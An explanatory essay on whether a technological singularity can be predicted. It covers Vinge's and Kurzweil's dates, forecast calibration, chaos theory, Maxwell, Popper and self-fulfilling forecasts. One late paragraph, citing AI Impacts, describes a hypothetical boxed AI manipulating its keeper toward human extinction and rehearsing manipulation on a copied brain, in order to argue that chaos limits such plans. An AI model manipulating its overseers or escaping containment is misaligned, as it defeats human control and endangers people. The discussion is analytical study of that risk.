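# What can be predicted about a technological singularity, and how precisely

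## The dispute over trends, dates and the unknowable

A technological singularity is a proposed transition in which greater-than-human intelligence makes change far faster than ever before. The name comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a formula stops giving a usable value, but a technological singularity doesn't require anything to become infinite. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled John von Neumann speaking of an approaching "essential singularity" in human history, though von Neumann probably had ordinary technical progress in mind. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism that many later writers rely on. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good thought it more likely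 than not that someone would build the first such machine in the twentieth century.

Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, gave the idea its best-known form. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) argued that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after that. He saw four ways this could happen: computers that "wake up", large networks that "wake up" along with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He based the date largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware over the preceding decades. Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years. Vinge accepted the point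 and gave specific years, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge said much less about what would come after superhuman intelligence. He reported that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future" because their most careful extrapolations now ended in something they could not imagine. He compared the change to the rise of humankind as other animals might have experienced it. In a later talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) compared our grasp of such a future to a flatworm's grasp of opera. He had put the point more mildly in 1998, when he told thirteen commentators recruited by the economist Robin Hanson that progress after superhuman intelligence would be "qualitatively less understandable" than progress before it.

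Vinge forecast a date range for the singularity and claimed that forecasting stops there. A person can accept either claim without the other, and Vinge's own confidence in the two differed over the years. When friends asked whether the singularity was on schedule, Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, kept the 2005–2030 range. He thought no one knew any more than before about the world after the singularity, but on whether they knew more about the run-up, he answered "maybe 'yes'".

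### Wall and surge

In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), a written exchange with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the philosopher Max More complained that the word "singularity" covered several different things. One, which he rejected, was a wall, a point beyond which nobody can say anything useful about the future. Another was a runaway of artificial minds that leaves humans behind, which he associated with the roboticist Hans Moravec. More himself believed in what he called a surge, in which technology keeps accelerating and transforms the human condition rapidly but without a break, and the rate of change need not come near infinity.

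The wall itself comes in two versions, as More noticed, and they have very different consequences. Some people put it at a fixed date, often around 2035. Others think of it as a horizon that moves. As change speeds up, we can see fewer years ahead, but the horizon also recedes as we travel, much as a driver in thickening fog sees less road and still always sees some. A moving horizon is compatible with a surge. Kurzweil agreed, and added that whatever happens at a given moment will be comprehensible to someone, even if that someone is a superintelligence. (He also showed that his equations yield either a surge or a true mathematical infinity after a rather small change in the assumptions.)

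A surge can also happen piecemeal. Max More expected people to be at different stages of it at the same time, and he thought very long lifespans were fairly likely to arrive before superintelligence. He did not think any of this was inevitable, because biological warfare might wipe out humanity first or a culture might turn against change.

### The 2002 exchange

When Kurzweil asked him for a date, More said that he could not answer with any precision and felt more confident predicting general trends than specific dates. He saw a clear and stable trend in the growth of computer power and storage density, but not in the breakthroughs still needed, especially in understanding human intelligence. He would say only "not earlier than 2020 and probably not later than 2100", though his hunch was roughly 2050.

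Kurzweil predicted that in 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation, and that the singularity would follow in about 2045. He had just made a public wager on the 2029 prediction with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. He left sixteen years between the two events because he thought passing the test would not by itself change human life very deeply, and that biotechnology, nanotechnology and much else would have to mature first.

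More argued that projections like these were too purely technical. Businesses had used computers for decades before the effect appeared in productivity figures in the mid-1990s, once companies had reorganised their work around the machines. Steel mills, electricity and the telephone had also taken decades to spread. As a consultant, he had watched companies buy customer-management software that worked well and then fail with it because they had not changed their procedures or their employees' incentives. He expected slow institutions to delay the effects of fast technologies. He admitted that he had no formal model of these delays, and that they might last two years or twenty.

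Kurzweil replied that the slow parts do not hold back the fast ones. People who still plough with oxen, for example, had not appreciably slowed Intel. Nor had two world wars and the Cold War slowed the underlying trends. He compared cultural and religious resistance to stones in a stream, which the water flows around. The controversy over stem cells, he said, had pushed researchers towards other ways of converting one cell type into another. He added that people were adopting new technology more quickly.

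That last example is weak, since Intel never depended on the ploughman. More is worried about the slow things that fast things do depend on, such as customers, procedures and trained staff. The two men were also partly talking about different events, because Kurzweil's best evidence is about what engineers can build and More's is about what happens in an economy afterwards. Both can be right if the machine arrives on Kurzweil's timetable but the economy takes as long to change as More expects.

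Kurzweil did have a reason for trusting his dates. He put the brain's capacity at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second and remarked that even an error of several orders of magnitude would move the prediction by relatively few years. If computing doubles every year, as he estimated at the time, a tenfold error moves the date by 3.3 years. But people disagreed by much more than tenfold. Vinge described a 1992 workshop at which some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain, while others suspected they fell short by a factor of up to ten billion. These views differ by a factor of ten million, or about 23 doublings, which would take 23 years if computing doubles annually and 46 if it doubles every two years. Both figures assume that only hardware is missing.

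Near the end, Kurzweil observed that his 2045 and More's "middle of the century" were perhaps only five years apart. That is true of their best guesses, but it leaves out the eighty-year range More had put around his.

### What a forecast can be about

People who argue about whether the singularity can be predicted are often answering different questions. A forecast may concern the direction of a trend, its rate, the date of an event, the details (such as who does it and with which design), or the effect on society.

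The direction of a trend is the easiest part to predict, and More and Kurzweil barely disagreed about it. But people who agree on direction can still disagree enormously about rate. Kurzweil estimated that the price-performance of processors doubled in about one year and the productivity of software developers in about six. At those rates, after 24 years price-performance would have improved almost seventeen million times and developer productivity sixteen times. Someone who thinks software is the bottleneck will therefore expect a very different future from someone who extrapolates from processors, even though both expect exponential growth.

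The speed of the transition was even more uncertain. In notes added to *Technological Singularity*, a reprint of his essay, Vinge (2013) distinguished a hard takeoff, in which the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, from a soft takeoff, which takes decades or perhaps more than a century. A hundred years is nearly three thousand times as long as three hundred hours. He hoped for a soft takeoff because people could plan for it, but his thirty-year forecast was compatible with both.

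Predicting a date requires a rate and a threshold, meaning a statement of what has to have happened. If the threshold is vague, the forecast is imprecise even when it names an exact year. Vinge's thirty years ran out in March 2023, and whether he was right by then depends on what counts as having "the technological means". Kurzweil has kept the same years but changed the event he attaches to one of them. According to Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*, his 2024 book keeps both 2029 and 2045. In 2002, the event for 2029 was a Turing test, which was the subject of a bet. In April 2026, as the Seoul Shinmun journalist 이 (2026) reported in *2032년 이후 노화로 죽지 않는 시대 온다…AI로 수명 되돌려*, Kurzweil told a San Francisco conference that artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the range of a human mind) would certainly arrive by 2029 at the latest, but conceded that its definition could be vague.

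How a singularity would happen is harder to predict than when. Vinge listed several routes without choosing one, and he expected the decisive step to surprise even the researchers who took it. Max More thought a network of computers and users, or ever closer links between people and machines, was likelier than a single runaway AI. Kurzweil's plan relied on reverse engineering the human brain, which he expected to be complete enough by 2029 to recreate the brain's powers, although he said this was not the only way. If a machine passes his test in 2029 by some other method, he will have predicted the date correctly but not the method.

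Vinge predicted in 1993 that automation would take over higher and higher levels of work until true technological unemployment arrived. He gave no separate date for this. More's history of office computers suggests that such effects are hard to date. A forecaster in 1970 could have been right about the direction and even the speed of computing, and still missed by decades when it would raise productivity.

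### What precision means

The precision of a date forecast depends first on the width of its interval. Vinge's range covers 25 years and More's covers 80, but a width means little without a probability. Phrases such as "I'll be surprised" and "probably not later" suggest a probability without specifying whether it is, say, 70 or 95 per cent. Others can test a forecaster who gives 80 per cent intervals, because over many such forecasts about eight in ten outcomes should fall inside them.

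A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration can only be measured over many forecasts, so it cannot be measured from a single forecast of a singularity, which is supposed to happen once. The best anyone can do is look at how the same person or method did on other questions. Kurzweil's earlier predictions are such a record, though reviewers disagree about how to score them.

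To score a record one can use a formula that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, square the result, and average over all the questions:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the probability and o is the outcome. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

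Suppose Anna and Ben each forecast the same ten technological events, six of which happen, and are scored by squared error, where lower is better. Anna says 90 per cent every time. She adds 0.01 for each of the six hits and 0.81 for each of the four misses, and averages 0.33. Ben says 60 per cent every time. He adds 0.16 for each hit and 0.36 for each miss, and averages 0.24. Anna scored better than Ben on every event that happened, so anyone who remembered only those would think her the better forecaster, but her larger errors on the four misses outweighed that advantage. She would have averaged 0.25 if she had said 50 per cent every time.

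Ben is perfectly calibrated, but to judge whether his forecasts are useful we also need to measure his skill, which is one minus the ratio of his score to the score of a simple baseline. Against a baseline of always saying 50 per cent, Ben's skill is 1 − 0.24/0.25, or 0.04, and Anna's is −0.32. But if everyone already knew that about six in ten such events happen, the sensible baseline would be 60 per cent. Ben gave every event that same probability, which doesn't help anyone tell which of the ten to expect, so his skill would be zero.

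Forecasting skill also gives a way, in principle, to measure the limit on prediction. The prediction horizon is the distance ahead beyond which a forecast does no better than a simple baseline. This horizon need not be the same for everything: it might be decades for the price of computing but two years for the name of the leading company. The claim that "we can't see past the singularity" therefore needs to specify what can't be predicted.

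More's range of 2020 to 2100 has a good chance of being right, and he was open about why he made it so wide. But in the same exchange he pointed out that the date matters for practical choices, such as whether to save heavily for a long human future or spend nearly everything before the world changes. The range is too wide to help with those choices. A 30-year-old deciding about a pension in 2002 would be 48 at the early date and 128 at the late one.

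An exact year has the opposite defect. Even if the evidence justified confidence in the 2040s, with every year of the decade equally likely, the chance of 2045 would be only one in ten. Kurzweil did say "around" 2045, but he gave neither a range nor a probability, so the forecast can't be checked for calibration. If the singularity came in 2052, he could reasonably call the forecast close, and a critic could reasonably call it a miss.

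### Schedules that nobody can move

Some forecasts are fatalistic schedules, which give an event a date and treat human choices and obstacles as unable to change it. This requires both that a trend has been regular and that nothing people do will disturb it. Evidence that the trend has been regular doesn't necessarily show that people can't disturb it, because it may have been regular only while people kept choosing to push it along.

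Kurzweil comes close to this. He told More that halting technological progress was "essentially impossible", and he treats wars and bans as too small to shift the curve. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who had talked with him, complained in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity* (2002) that Kurzweil reacted with blank incomprehension whenever the idea of influencing the singularity came up. That is one critic's account of private conversations, and the exchange with More does not fully support it. Kurzweil says there that technology could go badly wrong on the way and that people need to keep an eye on the ethics. He seems to regard the date as fixed but to think people can still affect how well things turn out.

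"If the technological Singularity can happen, it will," Vinge wrote in 1993, because any country that banned the research would only give another country the advantage. But he took seriously the possibility that it can't happen, and he thought people could still set the initial conditions. Such talk bothered More because of its effect on its audience. He already knew advocates of longer life who apparently neither exercised nor ate well, because they trusted medicine to cure ageing in time. He called people who wait like this "Passive Singularitarians", and Kurzweil said he shared the dislike.

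A better argument for Kurzweil's dates than fatalism is that the economy corrects itself. In a self-correcting system, a deviation sets off responses that reduce it. Some such systems return to a level, as a room returns to the temperature set on its thermostat. Others return to a growth trend, growing faster than usual after a setback until they have caught up.

Kurzweil claimed that after each recession, even the Great Depression, the economy "snaps back" to where it would have been anyway. Predicted dates depend on whether it does. If an economy that grows 3 per cent a year loses a tenth of its output and then catches up, it still reaches milestones further along the curve on time. If it merely resumes growing at 3 per cent, it reaches every later milestone about three and a half years late, and the next setback adds to the delay.

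## What chaos and feedback allow us to predict

A forecaster's error disappears if the economy catches up after a recession, and stays the same size if the economy only resumes growing. Chaotic systems magnify errors instead. Their rules are fixed and involve no chance, but tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially, so a forecaster who knows the rules perfectly can still be badly wrong.

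In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963), the meteorologist Edward Lorenz found this behaviour in three equations for a layer of fluid heated from below. He started the simulated fluid almost at rest and computed its motion step by step. It soon circulated at a nearly steady rate, speeding up and slowing down in swings that grew gradually for more than 1,500 steps. Then the circulation began to reverse direction, sometimes after one swing and sometimes after two, three or more, and it never settled into a pattern. The equations contained nothing random, and the heating was constant throughout.

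He argued that a system like this, which stays within bounds but never repeats itself, is unstable. Two states that differ imperceptibly can develop into two quite different ones, and since nobody can measure the present exactly, no method can forecast the distant future in detail. Lorenz was careful about applying this to the real atmosphere, which nobody has watched for long enough to be sure that it never repeats. Nor could he say how distant "distant" was: it might be a few days or a few centuries. (He didn't use the word "chaos" either, as Science News' *Born half a century ago, chaos theory languished for years* points out.)

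### The horizon formula

If small errors grow exponentially, a short formula gives the distance at which a forecast stops being useful:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Here δ is the error in measuring the starting state, Δ is the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, T is the time it takes the error to grow from δ to Δ, and ln is the natural logarithm. The growth rate, λ, is the Lyapunov exponent, and a larger λ makes T shorter. After a time t the error is δe^(λt), and setting this equal to Δ and solving for t gives the formula for T. If we set Δ to the error of a simple baseline, such as a guess from long-run averages, then T is the prediction horizon.

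The forecast horizon grows only with the logarithm of measurement accuracy, so better measurements extend it slowly. Suppose errors double every two days, which makes λ about 0.35 per day. Measuring the starting state 1,000 times more accurately then extends the forecast by about twenty days, because an error takes about ten doublings to grow a thousandfold. Another thousandfold improvement, which will probably be much harder to achieve, adds only another twenty days.

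The logistic map, a rule that fits on one line, behaves in the same way. It repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). Two sequences that start at 0.3 and 0.300001 reach 0.0434 and 0.0430 after ten steps, 0.177 and 0.151 after fifteen, and 0.942 and 0.033 after twenty. Errors in this map double at each step on average, and twenty doublings turn a millionth into roughly one, the whole width of the range.

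Yet we know exactly how often the sequence visits each part of that range. From almost any starting number, the share of steps it spends below x is (2/π) arcsin √x. About 20 per cent of its steps therefore fall below 0.1, another 20 per cent above 0.9, and only 6 per cent between 0.45 and 0.55. Someone who knows the starting number to six decimal places cannot predict the value a thousand steps later, and measuring the start a little more precisely would not help. But she can give that value a 20 per cent chance of being below 0.1, and over many such forecasts she will be well calibrated.

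### Weather and climate

Twelve years later, Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, estimated how fast errors in weather forecasts grow. Small errors doubled every four days in simple models of the atmosphere, and generally every two to four days in larger ones. The growth slows as the errors get bigger, and eventually the forecast is no better than a realistic weather map picked at random.

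Lorenz concluded that there was an absolute limit of a few weeks on forecasting day-to-day weather, whereas the horizon formula implies that ever finer instruments would keep extending the limit, though slowly. Errors in the smallest motions, which no model can represent, reach their full size within a fraction of a day and then spread to the larger motions. After a day or so they produce errors of about one degree in temperature and one metre per second in wind, which then double every three days. According to *The real butterfly effect*, a review of the history, Lorenz meant the phrase to describe an absolute limit of this sort, not just sensitivity to the starting state.

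A barrier can arise when each improvement in observation extends the forecast by less than the one before. Suppose that observing eddies half as large as before adds eight days to a forecast, halving the size again adds four, and each further halving adds half as much as the last. The total gain can never exceed sixteen days, however fine the instruments become. In *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the general condition for a barrier is that errors double faster at smaller scales and spread from small scales to large ones. Most meteorologists accept this theory, but some have objected that the equation behind Lorenz's model describes flow in only two dimensions. Another two-dimensional analysis, *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001), reached the opposite result, that the interaction of a great many parts can make the large-scale motion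 easier to predict. Whether small disturbances spoil a large-scale forecast therefore depends on how the small parts act on the large ones.

Climate is the statistics of the weather over a long period. We can't say whether it will rain in London on a particular day next July, but we can be confident that July will be warmer than January. Averages can be predicted further ahead than details, but only up to a limit. Lorenz suggested that yearly averages might be predictable two years ahead but not ten, and ten-year averages twenty years ahead but not a hundred. Such forecasts are possible because some parts of the system, such as sea temperatures and ice sheets, change slowly. He also observed that anyone can make an almost certainly excellent forecast for the next century by saying that the next ice age will not have begun, which shows that a forecast can be very likely to be right simply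 because its subject hardly changes.

Climate forecasts also depend on conditions outside the climate. Lorenz distinguished between what the climate will do and what it would do if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. An answer to the second question becomes a forecast only if someone also predicts that the carbon dioxide will double, which requires knowing about power stations and governments. Many claims about technology are conditional in the same way. "Computers will be a thousand times cheaper to run after ten more doublings" is true by arithmetic, but the date of the tenth doubling depends on whether people keep paying for it.

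### How errors grow with distance

Chaos is only one of the ways in which a forecast can deteriorate. To compare some simpler ones, suppose that next year's error is a fixed multiple, a, of this year's error plus a new random shock:

next error = a × present error + shock

Suppose the shocks are independent, with a typical size (standard deviation) of 1. If a is below 1, feedback pulls the system back towards a fixed level. If a is exactly 1, the shocks accumulate without fading. If a is above 1, feedback amplifies every deviation. The typical error then depends on how far ahead we predict, as follows.

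| Years ahead | Feedback towards a level (a = 0.8) | Accumulated shocks (a = 1) | Runaway feedback (a = 1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 25 | 1.7 | 5.0 | 24 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 10 | 30,000 |

When feedback pulls a system back towards a level, the error never exceeds about 1.7, so a forecast for a century ahead is as good as one for 25 years. When shocks accumulate, the error grows with the square root of time because independent shocks partly cancel, so a forecast four times as distant is only twice as uncertain. When feedback is runaway, the error soon grows by 10 per cent a year, which in the long run outweighs everything else. No real system can run away for ever, so its errors eventually level off, as they do in weather forecasts, when they are as large as the range of possible outcomes.

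The three processes are identical in the table's first row, and accumulated shocks and runaway feedback still look much alike after four years. A few years of data are often not enough to tell which process produced them. This makes forecasting a singularity difficult, because people who argue about it disagree over which process applies. Good's machine that designs a better machine is runaway feedback. Kurzweil's claim that the economy returns to its earlier path after a depression implies bounded errors, but around a rising trend rather than a fixed level. If shocks accumulate around a steady average rate of growth, the result is a random walk with drift, which some researchers have fitted to the costs of technologies.

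Even if a technology always returned to its trend, we could easily predict when it would reach a given level only if we knew the trend's slope. A return to trend after a recession does not correct an error in our estimate of the doubling time.

### Chaotic in detail, self-correcting as a whole

A system can be unpredictable in its details and still correct itself as a whole, as the fluid in Lorenz's 1963 model does. Whenever the fluid's motion becomes violent enough, friction and heat loss drain energy faster than the heating supplies it, so every solution ends up within the same bounds. When Lorenz started the fluid in states far from its usual ones, it soon reached the same pair of thin surfaces in the space of possible states. We now call such a set an attractor, meaning the states a system ends up in from many different starting points.

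States converge on an attractor even as the differences between them grow, because the equations flatten a small cloud of possible starting states while stretching it. During one circuit of the attractor, the cloud's volume shrinks to 0.00007 of what it was, but the cloud gets longer. A forecaster who knows only that the fluid began somewhere in the cloud will lose track of its position on the attractor but will still be right that it is on the attractor.

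This reasoning does not apply directly to technology. Lorenz's proof requires a bounded system, which must eventually come very close to a state it has already been in. The fluid returns to a fixed region, but computing power keeps reaching new levels, and a technology that keeps advancing need not come close to any earlier state. If technology corrects itself, it must return to a growth trend rather than a fixed region, and we need historical evidence that it does. Lorenz's theorem neither establishes that trend nor proves that technology is chaotic.

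### Kurzweil's gas

Kurzweil defends his smooth curves by comparing technology with a gas. The pressure of a gas is very predictable, even though nobody can predict the path of a single molecule. He argues that we may likewise know where technology as a whole is going without knowing which project or company will succeed.

The physics is sound. In his 1873 lecture *Molecules*, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell explained that the pressure of a gas comes from countless molecules striking the walls of its container, with each portion of the gas contributing independently of the rest. The molecules in the lecture hall were flying about at some seventeen miles a minute, he said, and people could stand up only because the blows on their backs balanced the blows on their faces. Since no one can follow a single molecule, Maxwell said in a passage reprinted by Today in Science History, physicists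 have to give up the "historical method" and use statistics, and no law they find that way can be absolutely precise.

When a total is the sum of N independent contributions of equal size, its percentage uncertainty is that of a single contribution divided by the square root of N. A cubic centimetre of ordinary air holds more than 10^19 molecules, so the chance variations come to less than one part in a billion. If laboratories each made progress that was uncertain by 100 per cent, their total would be uncertain by 1 per cent with 10,000 laboratories and by 50 per cent with four.

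Kurzweil therefore needs a great many contributors of roughly similar weight. Suppose one firm does half of the work in a field and a thousand small firms share the other half equally. Despite the thousand small firms, the total is about as uncertain as if four equal firms did everything.

He also needs the contributors to be roughly independent. Maxwell remarked that if all the molecules in the hall flew in the same direction, they would form a wind like the blast from a cannon. Similarly, a financial crash, a war or a chip shortage can affect every laboratory at once. Even if the correlation between any two laboratories is only 0.1, the uncertainty of the total cannot fall below about 32 per cent of that of a single laboratory, however many laboratories there are. Companies also copy one another and react to what they expect. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) notes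 that people in markets, unlike molecules, have an incentive to look for patterns and respond to them.

Finally, no single contribution must be large enough to dominate the average. Some quantities have heavy tails: one rare case can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones, so averages settle down very slowly or not at all. Scientific breakthroughs may be like this. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* gives the example of neural networks, which were on the fringe of AI research before 2012 and at its centre afterwards. Averaging the ordinary yearly progress of AI researchers in 2011 would not have predicted this shift.

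Even when all these conditions hold, the comparison explains less than Kurzweil needs. A gas in a closed vessel at a constant temperature has a constant pressure, so the analogy shows how a total can be steady when its parts are not, but it doesn't show why the total should double every year. The pressure prediction also depends on the temperature, volume and amount of gas, so it fails if somebody heats the vessel.

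The comparison works best for broad totals, such as how much computing a dollar buys worldwide, though even there it weakens if a few manufacturers supply most of the chips. It works worst for the date on which the first machine surpasses human intelligence, because that date depends on whichever team gets there first rather than on the average of all the others. Kurzweil needs the comparison to hold for both, because he derives his dates from the curves.

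### Singular points

A few months before his lecture on molecules, Maxwell described a very different kind of situation. His *Essay on Determinism and Free Will*, delivered in Cambridge in February 1873, called a condition unstable when an infinitely small change in the present can make a finite difference later. He gave examples of what he called singular points: a rock loosened by frost on a mountainside, a spark that sets fire to a forest, a little word that starts a war, and a spore that blights all the potatoes. He compared such a point to a watershed, where an imperceptible step determines which of two valleys we go down.

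Maxwell, whom readers often credit with anticipating chaos theory, thought singular points were isolated and made up no appreciable part of our lives. Between them, he said, we can often predict what people will do, especially people in crowds and people of settled character. Lorenz's fluid, however, is unstable at every moment. If history resembles Maxwell's mountain range, a trend can be reliable for decades and then depend on a single decision. If it resembles the fluid, detailed forecasts constantly lose accuracy, at a fairly steady rate.

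At a watershed, the best forecast we can give is a list of the valleys with a probability for each. Lorenz described something similar in climates. Some systems have more than one possible long-run climate, and chance may decide which prevails. Others stay in one climate for a very long time and then switch, as the Earth perhaps does between ice ages and warm periods. Lorenz warned that meteorologists had made all their standard observations during a warm period, and that the relationships they found might not have held during an ice age. Forecasters of a singularity have the same problem, since all their data come from a time when humans were the most intelligent beings on Earth.

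Transpolitica applies Maxwell's idea to the singularity and argues that we can't predict its timing or outcome in detail, although we can be sure that the change will be profound. The chapter compares this to a nuclear bomb triggered by radioactive decay. We know the result will be devastating without knowing when the bomb will go off.

The example proves less than it seems to, because physicists know the odds of radioactive decay precisely even though it is random. If the trigger has a half-life of ten years, the chance of an explosion is 50 per cent within ten years and 75 per cent within twenty. Nobody has such well-calibrated probabilities for the arrival of superhuman AI. We also know what a nuclear bomb does because people have exploded many of them, and we have no such experience with superhuman AI.

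### Does chaos limit a superintelligence?

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) argues that chaos should limit very intelligent forecasters just as it limits others. It treats intelligence as the ability to predict the future and plan accordingly, and tests how much vastly better knowledge would help. The test uses another one-line rule, in which the value is squared and reduced by 1.9 every second. If we know the starting value to within an angstrom, a ten-billionth of a metre, our predictions hold for 49 seconds. If we know it a million times more precisely, they hold for 74. Measuring down to the Planck length, which the paper takes to be the smallest measurable length, extends the original 49 seconds only about threefold. Even a crude measurement, however, is enough to predict that the value will stay between −2 and 2.

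The same paper reports a similar pattern in chess, which isn't chaotic but branches into a huge number of possible games. From 100 middle-game positions, the chess program Stockfish was no more likely to find the best move after searching about 2^30 positions than after searching 2^23, or 1/128 as many. The paper concludes that a machine with enormously more computing power might be only marginally better than people at predicting and planning.

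That conclusion goes too far. The chess experiment judged moves by an even longer search with the same program, so it measured only the gains from running one method for longer. The paper reports that AlphaZero, a program with a different design, beat Stockfish decisively. It also reports that a player who finds a better move only 5 per cent of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60 to 70 per cent of games, so a small advantage in foresight can matter a great deal where people compete.

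We also don't know how short the prediction horizon is for the things a superintelligence would care about. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* lists economics and the stock market among chaotic systems, while AI Impacts thinks some chaos in markets is likely but hard to prove. Neither source gives a measured Lyapunov exponent (λ) for a society, so we can't use the horizon formula to calculate whether society becomes unpredictable after a week or after a century. A single value probably wouldn't work for elections, wars and the price of computers anyway.

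Where chaos does apply, it rules out some plans entirely. AI Impacts describes a story people sometimes tell in which an AI shut in a box says something to its keeper, the keeper uses a slightly different tone of voice with the next person he meets, and a long chain of events leads from there to the end of humanity. No intelligence could foresee such a chain, because a chaotic process somewhere along it would make the later events unpredictable. Human brains may be one such process. AI Impacts estimates that chaos in neurons typically destroys a prediction in less than a second, so even a perfect copy of somebody's brain might soon stop behaving like the original. If so, an AI could not work out the perfect way to manipulate a person by rehearsing on a copy, though it could still use good rules of thumb about how people tend to react.

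Chaos leaves plenty of other things to exploit. The weather was as chaotic in 1700 as it is now, but people have since invented vaccines, aircraft and computers. An argument from chaos against superintelligence has to show that humans have already found most of the world's useful regularities, and nobody has shown that. AI Impacts compares three games. Almost everyone can play noughts and crosses perfectly, while nobody can plan a pinball shot more than a few bounces ahead. Chess lies in between, and machines overtook the best human player in 1997. It's an open question how many important skills resemble chess, but AI Impacts thinks people do badly at many things that don't seem inherently unpredictable.

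An agent often doesn't need to predict a chaotic system, because it can avoid or control it. An ideal pinball player would react faster than we do and keep the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table. Engineers can hold a pendulum upright by shaking its pivot rapidly. Control needs much less foresight than prediction if the agent can observe the system often and has enough power to push it back. If errors again double every two days, a plan that runs for forty days without adjustment magnifies its initial error about a million times, while an agent that checks and corrects the system daily faces an error that has grown by only 41 per cent since the last correction.

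## Whether new knowledge and superior minds defeat prediction

Unlike Lorenz's fluid, people learn new things and react to forecasts. Each of these facts has persuaded some thinkers that society is unpredictable for reasons unrelated to chaos. Vinge gave another reason, that minds far greater than ours might soon be running things.

### Popper's argument from new knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper used the word "historicism" for the view that the social sciences exist mainly to predict history, and that they can do so by finding the laws or trends beneath events. Popper (1972), in *La miseria del historicismo*, the Spanish edition of his 1957 book *The Poverty of Historicism*, explains that he had at first shown only that historicism was a poor method. Later he thought he had found a way to refute it, in five steps:

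1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. We cannot predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So we cannot predict the course of history.
4. So there can be no theory of history, comparable to theoretical physics, that would let us predict it.
5. Historicism therefore aims at something impossible.

Popper thought that even people who regard ideas as by-products of material conditions would have to accept that knowledge influences history. The hard part of his argument is showing that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. His informal reason is that if knowledge grows, we can't know today what we will discover only tomorrow. Anyone who had predicted the theory of relativity in full detail in 1900 would already have had the theory, so the discovery would have happened in 1900.

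He found this convincing but did not consider it a proof. In his formal proof, he tried to show that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods, because it would finish the calculation only after the event. He extended this to groups of predictors, and so to whole societies. If he is right, even a superintelligence can't know in advance what it will discover.

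However, a predictor may be able to predict a less advanced one. A teacher who knows algebra has a good idea of what her pupils will know next year. A superintelligence might likewise foresee human discoveries years before humans made them, although once it told anyone, society would have the knowledge. We are in the opposite position, trying to foresee what minds more advanced than ours will discover.

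Popper's argument rules out foreseeing the content of a discovery, but not foreseeing that discoveries will come, how quickly, or what they can't achieve. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up, physicists could say that it would either find the standard version of the Higgs boson or show that it didn't exist, but they couldn't say which. A patent office can estimate how many applications it will receive next year without knowing what the inventions will be.

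Even if knowledge strongly influences history, we may still be able to predict parts of it, because knowledge doesn't influence everything equally. Everyone who will be over forty in 2065 is already alive, which puts an upper limit on how many such people there will be, whatever medical discoveries are made, unless someone discovers how to copy people. Popper himself claimed only that we can't predict events to the extent that new knowledge may influence them. He also allowed predictions of what will happen under given conditions, such as the predictions economists use to test their theories.

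How much this matters for a singularity depends on whether an essential idea is still missing. The price of computing may keep falling whichever technique succeeds, as Kurzweil's comparison with a gas suggests. But if the first superhuman machine requires an idea that nobody has had yet, it is very hard to predict when someone will have it without knowing roughly what it is. That was More's difficulty when Kurzweil asked him for a date. Someone who believes existing methods need only more computing power can extrapolate without foreseeing any discovery. Popper's argument doesn't show which view is right.

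### Forecasts that change what they predict

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described a self-fulfilling prediction in which a sound bank fails because its depositors hear that it is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money. A prediction can also be self-defeating, as when a warning of heavy traffic persuades so many people to stay at home that the roads are clear. Both are reflexive forecasts, meaning that publishing them changes the outcome they describe. Chip makers, for example, used Moore's law, a well-known forecast in computing, as a target. A forecast that powerful AI is close may attract investors, who bring it closer, or alarm governments, who delay it.

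A public forecast can be correct even when people react to it, provided the forecaster knows how they will react. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed this in 1954 in *The Predictability of Social Events*, as did Herbert Simon in a separate paper on election forecasts that year. Grunberg and Modigliani considered producers who read a price forecast and change how much they supply. Simon considered voters who switch to the candidate leading in the polls, or to the one behind. In both cases, each correction to the forecast sets off a new reaction, but the forecaster can allow for this and publish a number that remains true once everybody has read it.

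To see why, let f(x) be the outcome if the forecaster publishes x. The forecast is correct if f(x) = x, in which case mathematicians call x a fixed point of f. Suppose x is a candidate's percentage of the vote and f is continuous, so that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. The outcome can't be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 100, so as the forecast rises from 0 to 100, the outcome starts at or above it and ends at or below it. Because f is continuous, the two must be equal at some point. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to several forecasts at once.

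Now suppose a panel publishes the number of years until the first superhuman machine, anywhere from 0 to 60. A short forecast alarms people, who demand controls that slow the research. A long one reassures them, and the research goes ahead unhindered. Say the actual wait is

f(x) = 30 − 0.5x

If the panel publishes a forecast of 10 years, the machine takes 25. If it publishes 30, the machine takes 15. Solving x = 30 − 0.5x gives x = 20, so a forecast of 20 years comes true.

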